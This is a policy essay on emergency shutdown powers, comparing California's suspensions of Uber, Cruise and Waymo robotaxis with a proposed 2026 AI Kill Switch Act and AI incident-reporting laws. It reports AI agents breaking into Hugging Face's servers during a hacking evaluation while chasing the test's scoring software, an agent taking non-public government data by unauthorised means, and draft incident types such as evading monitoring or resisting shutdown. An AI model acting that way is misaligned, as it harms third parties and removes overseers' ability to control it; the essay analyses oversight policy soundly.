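Chinese regulators can suspend generative AI services or have them blocked without going to court. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company that offers generative AI to the public in China must stop illegal output when it finds it, correct the problem (for example, by retraining the model) and report it. Regulators can suspend the service if the company refuses to correct a violation or if the violation is serious. They can also have foreign services blocked for breaking the rules.

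In 2024 the internet regulator in a district of Chongqing found that an AI writing website had produced prohibited information. It made the company suspend the site's text generation for 15 days and improve its checks on content. In June 2025 China's national regulator said that a campaign against the misuse of AI had dealt with more than 3,500 products, including apps and agents.

This speed has drawbacks. Chinese law treats political criticism as a danger alongside fraud and pornography, and courts rarely restrain the regulator. The rules also exempt companies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China, so an escape during a developer's internal test, like the one at Hugging Face, would fall outside these rules too.

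## What happened when authorities suspended driverless cars?

European and Chinese rules on AI mostly apply once a company offers a system to the public, so they may not cover a dangerous test. California's rules for driverless cars cover tests too. A company needs one permit from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to test an autonomous car on public roads and another to offer the car to the public, and the DMV can suspend either immediately. California officials first ordered a company to take autonomous cars off the road in 2016, so they have had more time than most regulators to learn what makes such an order work.

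### Uber's week in San Francisco

On 14 December 2016, Uber began carrying passengers in San Francisco in Volvos that could steer, brake and accelerate by themselves, with a person behind the wheel in case something went wrong. Twenty other companies had permits to test autonomous cars in California. Uber had not applied for one, although a permit cost only $150, according to *Uber Halts San Francisco Driverless Cars As DMV Revokes Test Fleet Registration* by the advocacy group Consumer Watchdog.

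The DMV sent Uber a cease-and-desist letter the same day. The department's chief counsel wrote that the launch was illegal because Uber had no permit, and that it would have been lawful with one, CBS SF reported. Two days later Anthony Levandowski, who led Uber's self-driving programme, said the company would not stop running the cars or apply for a permit.

Levandowski argued that Uber's Volvos were not autonomous vehicles under California law because they still needed someone to watch them. The law defined an autonomous vehicle as one that could drive without "active physical control or monitoring by a human operator". According to the Taipei Times, he also asked why thousands of Teslas with the Autopilot feature needed no permit if Uber's cars did.

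Uber's comparison with Tesla was partly fair, since both companies' cars relied on an attentive driver. But California's testing rules at the time required a human test driver. On Uber's reading, a company that met this requirement would not need the permit, which the state can't have intended.

Hours after Levandowski spoke, the state attorney general's office threatened to seek an injunction. Consumer Watchdog called for the arrest of Uber's chief executive, Travis Kalanick, claiming that driving without the permit was a crime punishable by up to six months in jail. Kalanick was not arrested, and Uber kept running the cars.

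The standoff ended on 21 December, when the DMV moved to revoke the registrations of Uber's 16 test cars. *Uber pulls self-driving cars from California roads* (Thanawala, 2016) reports that the DMV said it had issued the registrations improperly because the cars were not marked as test vehicles. Uber stopped the test the same day and gave the revocation as its reason, according to *Uber Suspends Its Self-Driving Car Test in San Francisco* (Kokalitcheva, 2016).

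Revoking the registrations worked because it made Uber's argument about the word "autonomous" irrelevant. An unregistered car can't lawfully use a public road even if a person drives it. The attorney general would have had to persuade a judge to accept the state's definition, but the DMV could revoke the registrations itself. The DMV also made it easy for Uber to resume, which it could do within 72 hours if it got a testing permit, according to The Drive's *California DMV Revokes Registrations for Autonomous Uber Fleet*.

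### The crash in Arizona

Uber had warned that it might take its cars to places with more favourable rules, according to KQED. The day after the DMV acted, it loaded them onto a lorry bound for Arizona. Governor Doug Ducey welcomed them, and the state required no special permit to test a car with a driver on board. Uber obtained a California permit a few months later but kept testing in Arizona.

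On the night of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving Volvos hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software never identified her as a pedestrian, and Uber had disabled the Volvo's built-in emergency braking for when the software was driving. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at her phone. The board also criticised Uber's safety culture and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

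Uber halted its tests in every city straight after the crash. Eight days later Ducey suspended the company's right to test in Arizona, calling the crash "an unquestionable failure". The cars were already parked, so the main effect of his order was that Uber could no longer decide by itself when to bring them back. Uber closed its Arizona programme in May.

The criminal case took far longer. In March 2019 a county prosecutor, Sheila Polk, announced that she had found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable, and gave almost no explanation. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Prosecutors could build a case against her because her one clear task was to watch the road and she had not been doing it. They would have found it harder to show who at Uber was criminally at fault for the software,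 the disabled brakes and the poor supervision of drivers.

### What Cruise left out

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. After one collided with a fire truck in August 2023, the DMV asked the company to halve its fleet on the road, according to InsideEVs, and Cruise agreed.

At about 9:30 pm on 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a woman on a crossing and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi braked hard, ran over her and stopped. Its software did not detect that she was underneath, so it tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7 miles an hour. She survived with serious injuries.

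Cruise met officials from the DMV and the highway patrol the next day. In its suspension order, the California DMV (2023) wrote that the video it saw at the meeting ended when the taxi first stopped, and that Cruise did not mention that the taxi had moved again. The department learned about the dragging from another government agency, asked for the full video and received it on 13 October.

On 24 October the California DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and for public service. It said publicly that the cars were not safe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. It left in place a third permit, for testing with a safety driver, so Cruise could keep working on the software.

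The taxi was in public service, not on a test, when it hit the woman. The DMV suspended the testing permit anyway, reasoning that Cruise's test cars might react to a pedestrian the same way. A regulator with power only over commercial products could not have suspended that permit.

Cruise had to stop at once, and police could impound any car it kept running under a suspended permit. The company had 60 days to request a hearing, but a request would not pause the suspension. The suspension had no end date, and Cruise could return only after it showed the DMV that it had corrected the problem. The DMV could therefore act before it knew why the software had behaved as it did. In Florida's case against OpenAI, by contrast, the state has to persuade a judge before the company has to do anything.

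Within days, Cruise took its driverless cars off the road nationwide (Hull and Welch, 2023, *GM’s Cruise grounds its entire fleet of driverless vehicles*). In November it recalled 950 vehicles and changed their software so they would stay still after a similar crash. It also lost most of its leadership and about a quarter of its workforce, according to Fortune (2024). The DMV never gave the driverless permits back, and General Motors stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024.

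### A criminal case about a report

Three authorities then fined Cruise, and all of them punished it for what it had told regulators.

| Authority | Complaint | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| California Public Utilities Commission, June 2024 | Withholding information for 15 days | $112,500 |
| National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), September 2024 | Incomplete crash reports | $1.5 million, regular reports and quarterly meetings |
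| US Justice Department, November 2024 | Giving NHTSA a false record | $500,000 and a three-year deferred prosecution agreement |

The California Public Utilities Commission regulates taxi services as well as power companies. Its *Joint Assigned Commissioner’s and Assigned Administrative Law Judge’s Ruling* (2023) required Cruise to explain why it should not face a penalty for giving incomplete information and making misleading public comments. Cruise offered to pay $75,000. In a later ruling, the commission asked why the company should not pay $7,500 for each of the 15 days it had withheld information. Cruise raised its offer to $112,500, the maximum penalty, according to Claims Journal (2024). But the commission rejected calls for an independent investigation, SFist (2024) reported.

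NHTSA, the federal car-safety regulator, used a consent order, which is a binding settlement. The order required Cruise to submit reports and meet with the agency quarterly, according to Transport Topics' *Cruise Penalized Over Incomplete Reports on Robotaxi Crash*. These requirements let NHTSA monitor Cruise's later operations, which a fine alone could not have done.

Prosecutors charged Cruise with giving NHTSA a false record to obstruct or influence its investigation. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, Cruise employees described the crash to NHTSA on the morning of 3 October without mentioning the dragging. They tried to show the full video, but technical difficulties stopped the relevant part from playing. That afternoon, the company filed a written report that left out the dragging, although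 it was supposed to describe events before, during and after the crash.

NHTSA got a copy of the complete video the same day, so Cruise had not hidden all the evidence. But Cruise never corrected the written report, and it omitted the dragging from another report ten days after the crash. Cruise admitted the offence, which shows that a company can commit a crime by filing a misleading summary even if the regulator already has footage that contradicts it.

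Prosecutors had to prove what Cruise employees intended when they reported the crash, which ordinary evidence such as emails and interviews can show. They did not have to prove that anyone at Cruise expected the taxi to drag a pedestrian, so they avoided much of the difficulty of linking a machine's behaviour to a human state of mind.

Under the deferred prosecution agreement, Cruise had to cooperate with investigations, run a safety compliance programme and report on it every year. But the agreement came more than 13 months after the crash, and General Motors abandoned the taxi business less than four weeks later, which left prosecutors little to supervise. The criminal case mainly gave companies a reason to tell regulators the truth, since the DMV's suspension had already brought the cars under control.

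General Motors had faced a similar prosecution in 2015, when it agreed to forfeit $900 million after admitting that it had failed to tell consumers and NHTSA about a deadly safety defect, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Attorney of the Southern District of New York Announces Criminal Charges*. The company also had to accept an independent monitor, who reviewed how it reported safety problems. A company that misleads a regulator could therefore pay much more than Cruise's modest fine.

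Executives can face charges of this kind too. In 2016 hackers stole data about 57 million of Uber's passengers and drivers while the FTC was investigating an earlier breach at the company. Uber's security chief, Joe Sullivan, arranged to pay the hackers $100,000 and had them sign agreements falsely stating that they had taken no data. In 2022 a jury convicted him of obstructing the FTC and concealing a crime, and a judge later sentenced him to three years' probation.

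Prosecutors could use the same laws against an executive at OpenAI or Anthropic who falsified logs that the FTC had demanded. Cruise's omission was criminal because NHTSA required a report and Cruise filed a false one. But a developer that has no duty to report a break-in can usually stay silent about it without committing this crime, as long as nobody is investigating the break-in.

### Waymo's repairs

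A suspension can stop a car the same day, but the company still has to find and fix the fault. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, has twice had trouble doing so.

In December 2025 Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles because some had driven past school buses that were letting children on or off. The cars stopped or began to stop for a bus, then drove on while its lights were still flashing, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The recall was a software update that Waymo said it had finished installing by 17 November. The school district in Austin, Texas, reported another violation after that, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls more than 3,000 vehicles over faulty software*. A year later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had failed. Most of the violations had happened after Waymo said the update was in place, according to The Straits Times'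 *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

The second problem was roadworks. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) contains Waymo's own chronology. In April 2026 its cars drove past signs and into closed sections of freeway in Phoenix six times. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had changed how it handled closures. On 18 May seven cars drove between cones into lanes under construction in the San Francisco area. The company restricted freeway driving again the next day, and in June it recalled 3,871 vehicles.

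Waymo told NHTSA that the cars had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, failed to recognise the construction zones, or both. New software was meant to recognise construction zones better and slow the cars when they might be entering one. Waymo owned every car, so it did not have to contact customers, and it updated the whole fleet in two weeks.

The update did not solve the problem. Waymo reported 11 more incidents in closed freeway lanes after 1 October, according to Boursorama's *Waymo explique que ce rappel fait suite à 11 nouveaux incidents*, a translated Reuters report. On 6 November the company narrowed the conditions in which its cars could use freeways, but on 9 November three of them entered lanes that workers had closed with cones.

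On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in California, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". It also cited a Waymo that had tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic in San Francisco, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Waymo then took its driverless cars off freeways in other states. It announced another recall, of nearly 4,500 vehicles, but was still working on the repair later that month. As of early December, no public report showed that the DMV had lifted the ban.

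Waymo said the recent incidents in closed lanes had caused no collisions or injuries. The DMV could act without waiting for someone to get hurt because its rules concern danger to the public. Its order was narrow. Waymo could still carry passengers on ordinary streets, including in more than 1,000 taxis in Los Angeles, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026). It could also test on freeways with a human behind the wheel. Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026), from a less established outlet, says that rules the DMV adopted in April gave it the power to impose such targeted limits.

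Waymo had quickly stopped its cars in May, but it overestimated how well it had fixed them. Because of the ban, the DMV now decides when the cars can return, and Waymo has to give it evidence that they can handle roadworks and emergency vehicles. That evidence will need to include situations unlike the ones that caused the recall. Otherwise the DMV could approve a repair that works only in those situations.

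### When the cars stop by themselves

Chinese regulators had to respond after more than 100 taxis run by Baidu's Apollo Go service stalled in the streets of Wuhan on 31 March 2026, stranding passengers and blocking traffic. Local police thought a system fault was the likely cause.

Chinese authorities suspended Baidu's Apollo Go in Wuhan and stopped issuing new licences for autonomous vehicles nationwide, according to unnamed sources cited in *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*, a Bloomberg report published by The Straits Times. Companies could not add cars to their fleets, start new tests or expand to new cities. Two of Baidu's rivals, Pony AI and WeRide, said their existing services were running normally. Reuters could not immediately verify the licence freeze, according to *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage, Bloomberg News reports*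 in The Standard.

If Bloomberg's account is right, regulators limited the risk from a fault that Baidu had not publicly explained, without taking driverless taxis away from everyone who used them in other cities. An order to switch off a company's cars could also cause the same chaos as the outage, unless it gives the cars time to park first.

### What officials lack with software agents

Probably the most important difference is that an AI developer generally needs no permit to train a model or test an agent. Because Cruise needed one, the DMV could stop it without going to court and leave it to prove that its cars were safe. An authority that wants to stop an agent usually has to find a law that the developer has broken or may soon break, and then gather evidence that the developer holds. That is especially difficult when nobody can explain the agent's behaviour. The Commerce Department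 avoided this problem in June by suddenly requiring Anthropic to have a licence, but its authority to do so was doubtful.

Officials also knew how many cars they were regulating. The DMV had a registration for each of Uber's 16 Volvos, and it could ask Cruise to halve its fleet and expect to see fewer taxis on the street. In contrast, no public register listed the roughly 1,200 agents OpenAI ran in the test that led to the Hugging Face attack. A developer can create that many agents in minutes and delete them the same day.

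An AI developer may have better control over its agents than a car company has over its cars. If the agents run on the developer's own servers, it can cut them all off at once, without leaving stopped vehicles blocking junctions. But an official outside the company would have trouble checking that it had done so.

AI developers have some reporting duties under the EU's rules on serious incidents and under California's SB 53, which has required developers of the most advanced models to report certain incidents since January 2026. But SB 53 generally counts a loss of control only if it causes death or injury, so a quiet break-in like the one at Medicare might not qualify. By contrast, NHTSA can require a report about a dented bumper, and carmakers must also report safety defects that have not yet caused a crash. If AI developers had a duty this broad, regulators would hear about more near misses,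 and prosecutors could charge a developer that lied about them.

Driverless cars also make their mistakes in public. Another agency told the DMV about the dragging when Cruise did not. Highway patrol officers saw the Waymo in San Francisco and blocked it with their cars, according to Freedom Bunker. By contrast, an AI agent that enters a government portal may go unnoticed. Police can seize a server as evidence, but it may also serve thousands of other customers, and the agent may already be running somewhere else.

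California could not stop Uber from taking its cars to another state, but the company had to move them by lorry. An AI developer could move a test to a data centre in another state or country with no visible sign. The DMV's orders also applied only in California, but Cruise and Waymo chose to stop in other states too. They needed passengers and local officials to trust their cars, which gave them a reason to do more than the law required. A developer running an internal test has no passengers to reassure, so it may feel less pressure to do the same.

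## What would a dedicated government shutdown power contain, and could companies obey it?

California's Department of Motor Vehicles could take Waymo off the freeways because a company needs the state's permission to run driverless cars. No American official has similar power over an AI model. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) in the US House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a developer to slow, restrict or shut down an AI system, but would not require a permit to build one.

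Lieu argues for the bill mainly by citing the June shutdown of Anthropic's models under export law. He wrote that the government had "to improvise with a blunt trade instrument" and had no options between doing nothing and causing a worldwide shutdown. He added that procedures should be created before an emergency, not during one.

Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the bill would require a developer to build the means of shutting down its own system and to use them when ordered. No official could shut down the system themselves, and Homeland Security would get no direct access to the developer's servers.

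### Who would need a switch

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a draft published by Lieu's office, covers an AI system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at current US cloud prices. It covers a company that operates such a system, offers it to others through an online service, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. It exempts personal, academic and non-commercial uses. The revenue threshold would probably limit the bill to major developers, according to TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs*.

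If the revenue test applied to each model separately, Homeland Security could not act against a new model until the year after its release. Claude Fable 5, for example, had no 2025 revenue because it was only three days old when the Commerce Department acted against it.

A better reading is that a company qualifies through its established models, and the department's power then extends to all of its systems above the computing threshold, including unreleased ones. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes the bill more narrowly, as covering only systems offered to third parties. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of Homeland Security that would run the scheme, could settle this when it updates the definitions of covered companies and systems, which it would have to do within 90 days of the bill becoming law and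 every year after that. It would also need to review the $100 million figure, because computing gets cheaper and a developer could later build an equally capable system for less.

CISA would also have 90 days to write rules requiring each company to be able to do four things:

- stop inference, which means running a trained model to produce answers or actions
- end users' access to the system
- suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use
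- shut the system down

The draft does not define "shut down" or mention training. An order to stop inference would probably cover agents that act during training, since a model that learns by trial and error has to run inference to produce actions, but it might not stop a developer from training a model on text.

CISA would also have to consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing a system, disabling one of its abilities or moving customers to an earlier version. It would not have to require them, so the agency's rules would determine whether companies must provide the intermediate options that Lieu found missing in June.

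The draft also does not require companies to test their switches. CISA could and should require this in its rules, because a company that has never cut off its main product doesn't know what will break. Oddly, CISA's voluntary standards for shutting down a system would be due three months after its mandatory rules.

A company that corrected a trivial breach or a technical defect within 30 days of discovering it would not be in violation. This grace period is reasonable for late paperwork, but a switch that fails during an emergency also has a technical defect. A company that repaired the switch three weeks later could argue that it had never broken the law.

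### From an incident to an order

Homeland Security could give an emergency order only after a "covered incident", and the draft describes four kinds:

1. The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
2. The system does something its developer or operator did not intend, causing at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage.
3. The system conceals its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
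4. Its developer or operator loses control of it, meaning that the system pursues a goal they did not intend.

The draft's examples of lost control include a system that changes its own safety restrictions or gains unauthorised access to its own weights. But its definition is much broader, and also covers a customer-service agent that pursues an unintended goal by ending calls quickly instead of solving problems. Homeland Security could not lawfully shut down a model over such a minor fault, because an order must be proportionate to the incident, but it could still use the fault as grounds for some other order. That is a worry given that the Pentagon and the Commerce Department pressed Anthropic in opposite directions within a few months.

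A company would have to report a covered incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it. The secretary of homeland security, acting through CISA, would consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, decide whether a covered incident had occurred, and choose what to order.

The draft requires that an incident "has occurred", so officials could not act on a danger they only expect. That makes it hard to see how the bill would have helped in June, though its sponsors claim it addresses the problems with Anthropic's models (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). The June dispute was about a jailbreak, and no public account suggests that Fable 5 had hidden anything or pursued a goal of its own. Homeland Security would have had to stretch the definition of an incident, much as Commerce stretched export law.

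A company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but it would have to obey the order in the meantime. If the secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail automatically. The company could also appeal to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, within 60 days of the order. Appeals courts can usually suspend an agency's order while they consider a case, and nothing in the draft prevents this.

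This is a clearer path to a judge than Anthropic had in June. But under the draft, the secretary would have to explain the decision to Congress and not to the company. The draft also sets no end date for an order and no conditions for lifting one. When the DMV suspended Cruise, it at least told the company that it had to show it had corrected the problem.

After a hearing, Homeland Security could fine a company up to $2 million a day for violating the general rules and up to $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. It could also refer the case to the attorney general, who could ask a court for an injunction.

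### Hugging Face and Medicare under the bill

The incidents at Hugging Face and Medicare show how these definitions might work. OpenAI would almost certainly be a covered company, because it earns far more than $500 million from its models.

| Test in the draft | Hugging Face, July | Medicare portal, June |
|---|---|---|
| Outside "red-teaming or other structured testing" | Disputed | Depends on why the agent was doing the research |
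| Interference with a shutdown instruction | No public evidence | No public evidence |
| Ten deaths or $100 million in damage | None reported | None reported |
| Concealment from monitoring | Possible | No clear evidence |
| Pursuit of an unintended goal | Probably | Doubtful |

The attack on Hugging Face began during a test of hacking skills, and the draft excludes anything that happens within "red-teaming or other structured testing". The draft defines red-teaming as adversarial testing in a controlled environment that simulates real-world conditions.

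OpenAI could argue that the whole attack was part of a test. The company said the incident "occurred during an internal evaluation", in a statement quoted in Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*. The agents were still trying to do well in that evaluation when they broke in. The draft does not define "other structured testing" or limit it to controlled environments, so even a badly contained test might qualify.

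Homeland Security could answer that the agents left the test when they entered Hugging Face's live servers. If a virus being studied in a laboratory infects people in the nearest town, those infections happen outside the experiment, even if the experiment is still running. This is the better reading because developers need to be able to provoke bad behaviour safely without reporting every result, but that reason for the exclusion no longer applies once an agent enters a stranger's computer.

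A court might still side with OpenAI. Since 2024, federal judges have not had to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law. Roll Call reported that CISA would decide which incidents the bill covers, but the draft lets CISA update only the definitions of companies and systems. Congress could remove the doubt by stating in the bill that the exclusion ends when a system enters someone else's computer without permission.

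If the exclusion did not apply, Homeland Security would have a good case that OpenAI had lost control. METR's investigators concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's scoring software worked, a goal OpenAI had not given them. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, said in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) that the system "was directed to do something, and then did it", which would mean there was no unintended goal. But he was speaking in July, a month before METR's investigators published what they had learned from the agents' messages.

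Thierer's description fits the Medicare breach better. The agent was pursuing the goal OpenAI had given it, but by an unauthorised method. The draft counts disobeying instructions in "critical infrastructure or another high-stakes context", but officials would have to identify an instruction the agent broke and argue that a statistics portal was a high-stakes setting. The bill probably would not cover this breach, even though the agent took non-public data from a foreign government.

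Even if the bill covered both incidents, an order would have come too late to stop either. OpenAI did not say its models were responsible for the attack on Hugging Face until eight days after it ended. OpenAI had documented the Medicare breach by 12 August, so the bill would have required a report by 27 August, two weeks before OpenAI emailed Services Australia. But that report would have gone to the US government, and the draft does not require anyone to tell the victim.

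Thierer also doubts that the government could use the power quickly enough. This objection is strong for a break-in that lasts a few days but weaker for a continuing danger, such as an agent that keeps entering hospitals' computers. The duty to maintain a switch may matter more than the power to order its use, because a company that notices a problem can shut down its own system without waiting for three government departments to confer.

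Thierer also worries that companies would do only what the rules require and stop competing on safety. But Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, which supports the bill, argues that developers who can stop their agents will win more customers. Which of them is right would depend partly on the rules. A company could satisfy a list of required features with a switch that doesn't work, but it would have more trouble faking a successful drill in front of inspectors.

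### What happened to the bill

The draft is time-stamped 1:07 pm on 13 July, the last day of the attack on Hugging Face. Hugging Face had not yet announced the break-in, so the drafters could not have written the testing exclusion with it in mind. Ten days later, the sponsors presented the bill as a response to the attack.

The important parts do not seem to have changed between the draft and the introduced bill. PRIA's *AI Kill Switch Act*, a legislation-tracking service's summary of the introduced bill, gives the same thresholds, deadlines and fines as the draft. The official U.S. House record gives the same long title. In November, Broadband Breakfast still quoted the testing exclusion in the draft's words and asked whether the bill would cover an incident like the one at Hugging Face. Other parts of the text may have changed slightly.

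As of 26 November, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. PRIA listed 12 cosponsors in October, ten Democrats and two Republicans, and no recorded votes. Lieu wants the House to pass the bill before this Congress ends on 3 January. If Congress doesn't pass it by then, the sponsors will have to introduce it again.

The bill may have a better chance next year, because the Democrats won control of Congress in November and Lieu will join the House leadership in January. But President Trump could veto it, and he has "bristled at anything that could hinder the industry", according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). The law firm Crowell & Moring says that both parties are interested in kill switches, but that the scope and timing of any law are uncertain (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*,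 2026).

### Laws that require reports or audits

Most other AI safety laws and bills would tell the government what developers are doing without letting it shut down their systems.

| Law or proposal | Status | Incident reports | Audits | Shutdown order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | In a House committee | Within 15 days | By the government, after an order | Yes |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | In a House committee | Within 7 days | Commerce can inspect records | No express power |
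| FRONTIER Act | In a House committee | Required | By independent organisations | None reported |
| California's SB 53 | In force | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Not required | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | In force from 1 January 2027 | Within 72 hours | Not required | No |
| Illinois' SB 315 | Enacted | Required | Apparently required | None apparent |
| UK amendment | Proposed by one MP | None reported | None reported | Yes |

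Moran's other bill, the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026, H.R. 9477), would handle tests better than the Kill Switch Act. It too excludes behaviour that developers provoke in tests, but only if the test alone elicited the behaviour and was designed to do so, the model was not in production use, and the behaviour does not indicate how the model would act in use. OpenAI designed its test to make agents hack, but presumably not to make them hack Hugging Face, so the company would probably have had to report the attack.

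It would probably have had to report the Medicare breach as well, because the bill covers any attempt by a model to gain unauthorised access to a system. A developer would also have to report a near miss if it avoided a serious danger only by luck or because somebody outside the company stepped in.

In return, governments could not use a report to regulate or sue the company that filed it. They could still sue if they found the same facts independently, and they could use a report to prevent a danger to the public. If Congress passed both bills, a report to the Commerce Department could lead to a Homeland Security shutdown order, but California could not use that report in a lawsuit against the company. This protection should make companies more candid, but investigators would have to find the evidence again.

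H.R. 9477 would let the Commerce Department "require corrective action", but only to enforce the bill's reporting rules, not as a general shutdown power. The draft's example is making a company hand over missing records. The House sent the bill to its Energy and Commerce Committee on 25 June, according to LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026).

California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to send the state summaries of how they assess catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. But it defines the incidents they must report narrowly, and it gives the state no power to stop a model. The legislature had tried to go further in 2024 with SB 1047, which would have required developers, before they started training a large model, to be able to shut it down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

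Congress might override some of the state laws. The FRONTIER Act, introduced on the same day as the Kill Switch Act, would require developers to plan for severe risks and submit to independent review. The office of one sponsor, Lori Trahan, said the act would turn the safety laws in California, New York and Illinois into federal ones (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). In November, Trahan outlined a new version that would leave stronger state laws in place, but she had not published its text by the end of the month.

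For a case like Fable 5's, the American AI Security Act would be more useful than any of these reporting laws. It would give the National Security Agency at least 30 days to examine a powerful model before release, and the developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before deploying it. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the developer could deploy the model if the government missed its deadline. Because the review applies to releases, it might not cover a developer's internal tests.

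The British amendment, which a member of parliament proposed adding to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, comes closest to the Kill Switch Act. According to Mondaq, the amendment would let the government shut down an AI system or a data centre running one. Ministers would need reasonable grounds to believe that the system was compromised and likely to disrupt critical infrastructure on a large scale or harm human life.

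British ministers could therefore act before the harm happened. But "compromised" fits a hacked system better than one that misbehaves by itself, so a court might have to decide whether the word covers a rogue agent. The power over data centres would help if a developer abroad ignored an order while its model ran in Britain, but using it could also cut off other customers in the same building.

### What a company would have to do

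If Homeland Security ordered a developer to shut down its most popular model, ending customers' access would be the easiest part, because nearly all of them reach the model through data centres. Anthropic cut off access to two models within seven hours of receiving the Commerce Department's letter in June.

Stopping every copy takes more work. A large developer may run several versions of a model at once, including some adapted for particular customers and some that only its employees use. Its engineers need an accurate list of these versions, and the order has to specify which ones it covers. Unlike Commerce's June letter, an order to stop inference would also apply to the developer's American employees.

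Agents may be in the middle of a task when a shutdown order arrives. An agent usually consists of a model that chooses each step and ordinary software that carries it out. If engineers stop the model, it can't choose another step, but a program it has already started may keep running on someone else's computer. The developer must also cancel those programs, withdraw the agent's passwords and warn the owners of any computers involved. Some tasks are safer to finish than to abandon. If an agent is halfway through moving a hospital's appointments to a new system, an immediate stop could leave some patients' appointments missing from both systems.

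Other companies also run copies of these models. Amazon and Google offer Claude through their cloud services, for example, and Microsoft offers OpenAI's models through its own. A cloud company might itself fall under the bill if it earned at least $500 million from a model. Otherwise the order would bind only the developer, which would need a contract requiring the cloud company to act at once. Shutting down a copy on a customer's own premises is even harder because, as Mondaq points out, someone must be able to send the command remotely and the customer must not have blocked it.

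During a shutdown, the draft would require the developer to preserve the model's weights and telemetry, the records a system automatically produces about its own operation, as evidence. The developer therefore couldn't comply by deleting the model. Engineers would also need to save anything held only in a computer's temporary memory before switching it off. The duty would begin only with the order, which could come weeks after the incident, and the draft does not specify how long the duty would last. The cost could be considerable, judging by what OpenAI spent searching its records.

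Hospitals and other services that depend on the model would need a warning. The draft requires the developer to notify users "to the extent practicable", but not in advance. In an emergency, a warning that arrives an hour after the software stops is of little use to a doctor. The hospital may also have bought its note-taking software from a smaller company that uses the model. The developer would then know only the smaller company, which would have to pass the warning on.

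CISA would have to consider critical infrastructure when it wrote its rules, though the draft does not clearly require the secretary to consider it again before giving an order. Moving customers to an earlier version would often be the least disruptive remedy, but it works only if that version doesn't have the same fault, and nobody can be sure of that until someone finds the cause.

Organizations that depend on an AI service can't expect much help from their contracts if it is shut down. According to Mondaq, Anthropic's standard terms let it suspend a service that the law prohibits without compensating customers for the consequences. Mondaq's advice to businesses includes keeping AI out of critical processes, using older models where they are good enough, and having another provider or a manual method ready. A hospital that followed this advice could keep treating patients during a shutdown,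 so officials would have less reason to hesitate before ordering one.

Finally, the company would have to prove that it had obeyed. It would send Homeland Security a confirmation, which CISA would verify through an audit, operating records or an inspection. Anyone can check whether a public chatbot has stopped answering, but to find out whether employees are still running the model, inspectors would need records of what each group of chips was doing. They could compare those records with electricity use and cloud companies' bills, which a developer would find harder to falsify than its own logs.

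CISA might struggle to do this well. MeriTalk reports that Representative Josh Gottheimer, who sponsored the American AI Security Act, has urged Congress to make sure the agency has enough staff and money for its existing work. CISA would also need people who understand how developers run their models, and they can usually earn more working for the developers.

A developer can obey a shutdown order without understanding why its agents misbehaved, but restarting them safely is harder. Nat Purser, who works for a group that supports mandatory audits, told AP that it is "getting harder to understand why they're doing what they're doing". The draft leaves the secretary to decide how much explanation would be enough.

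### Why nobody can recall open weights

None of these steps would work for a model with open weights, because anyone who has downloaded it can run it without contacting the developer again. The developer can delete the original file, stop offering its own online service and change the licence for future downloads. But it can't switch off existing copies remotely, and it probably doesn't know who has them.

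The Kill Switch Act would mostly avoid this problem by not covering open-weight models. A developer that only publishes weights offers no online service and may earn little directly from the model, so it would not meet the definition of a covered company. When CISA updates the definitions, it must consider how developers make their weights available. If it extended the rules to open-weight developers, it would in effect forbid them to publish weights, because they would have to maintain the ability to shut down their models and could not do so after publication.

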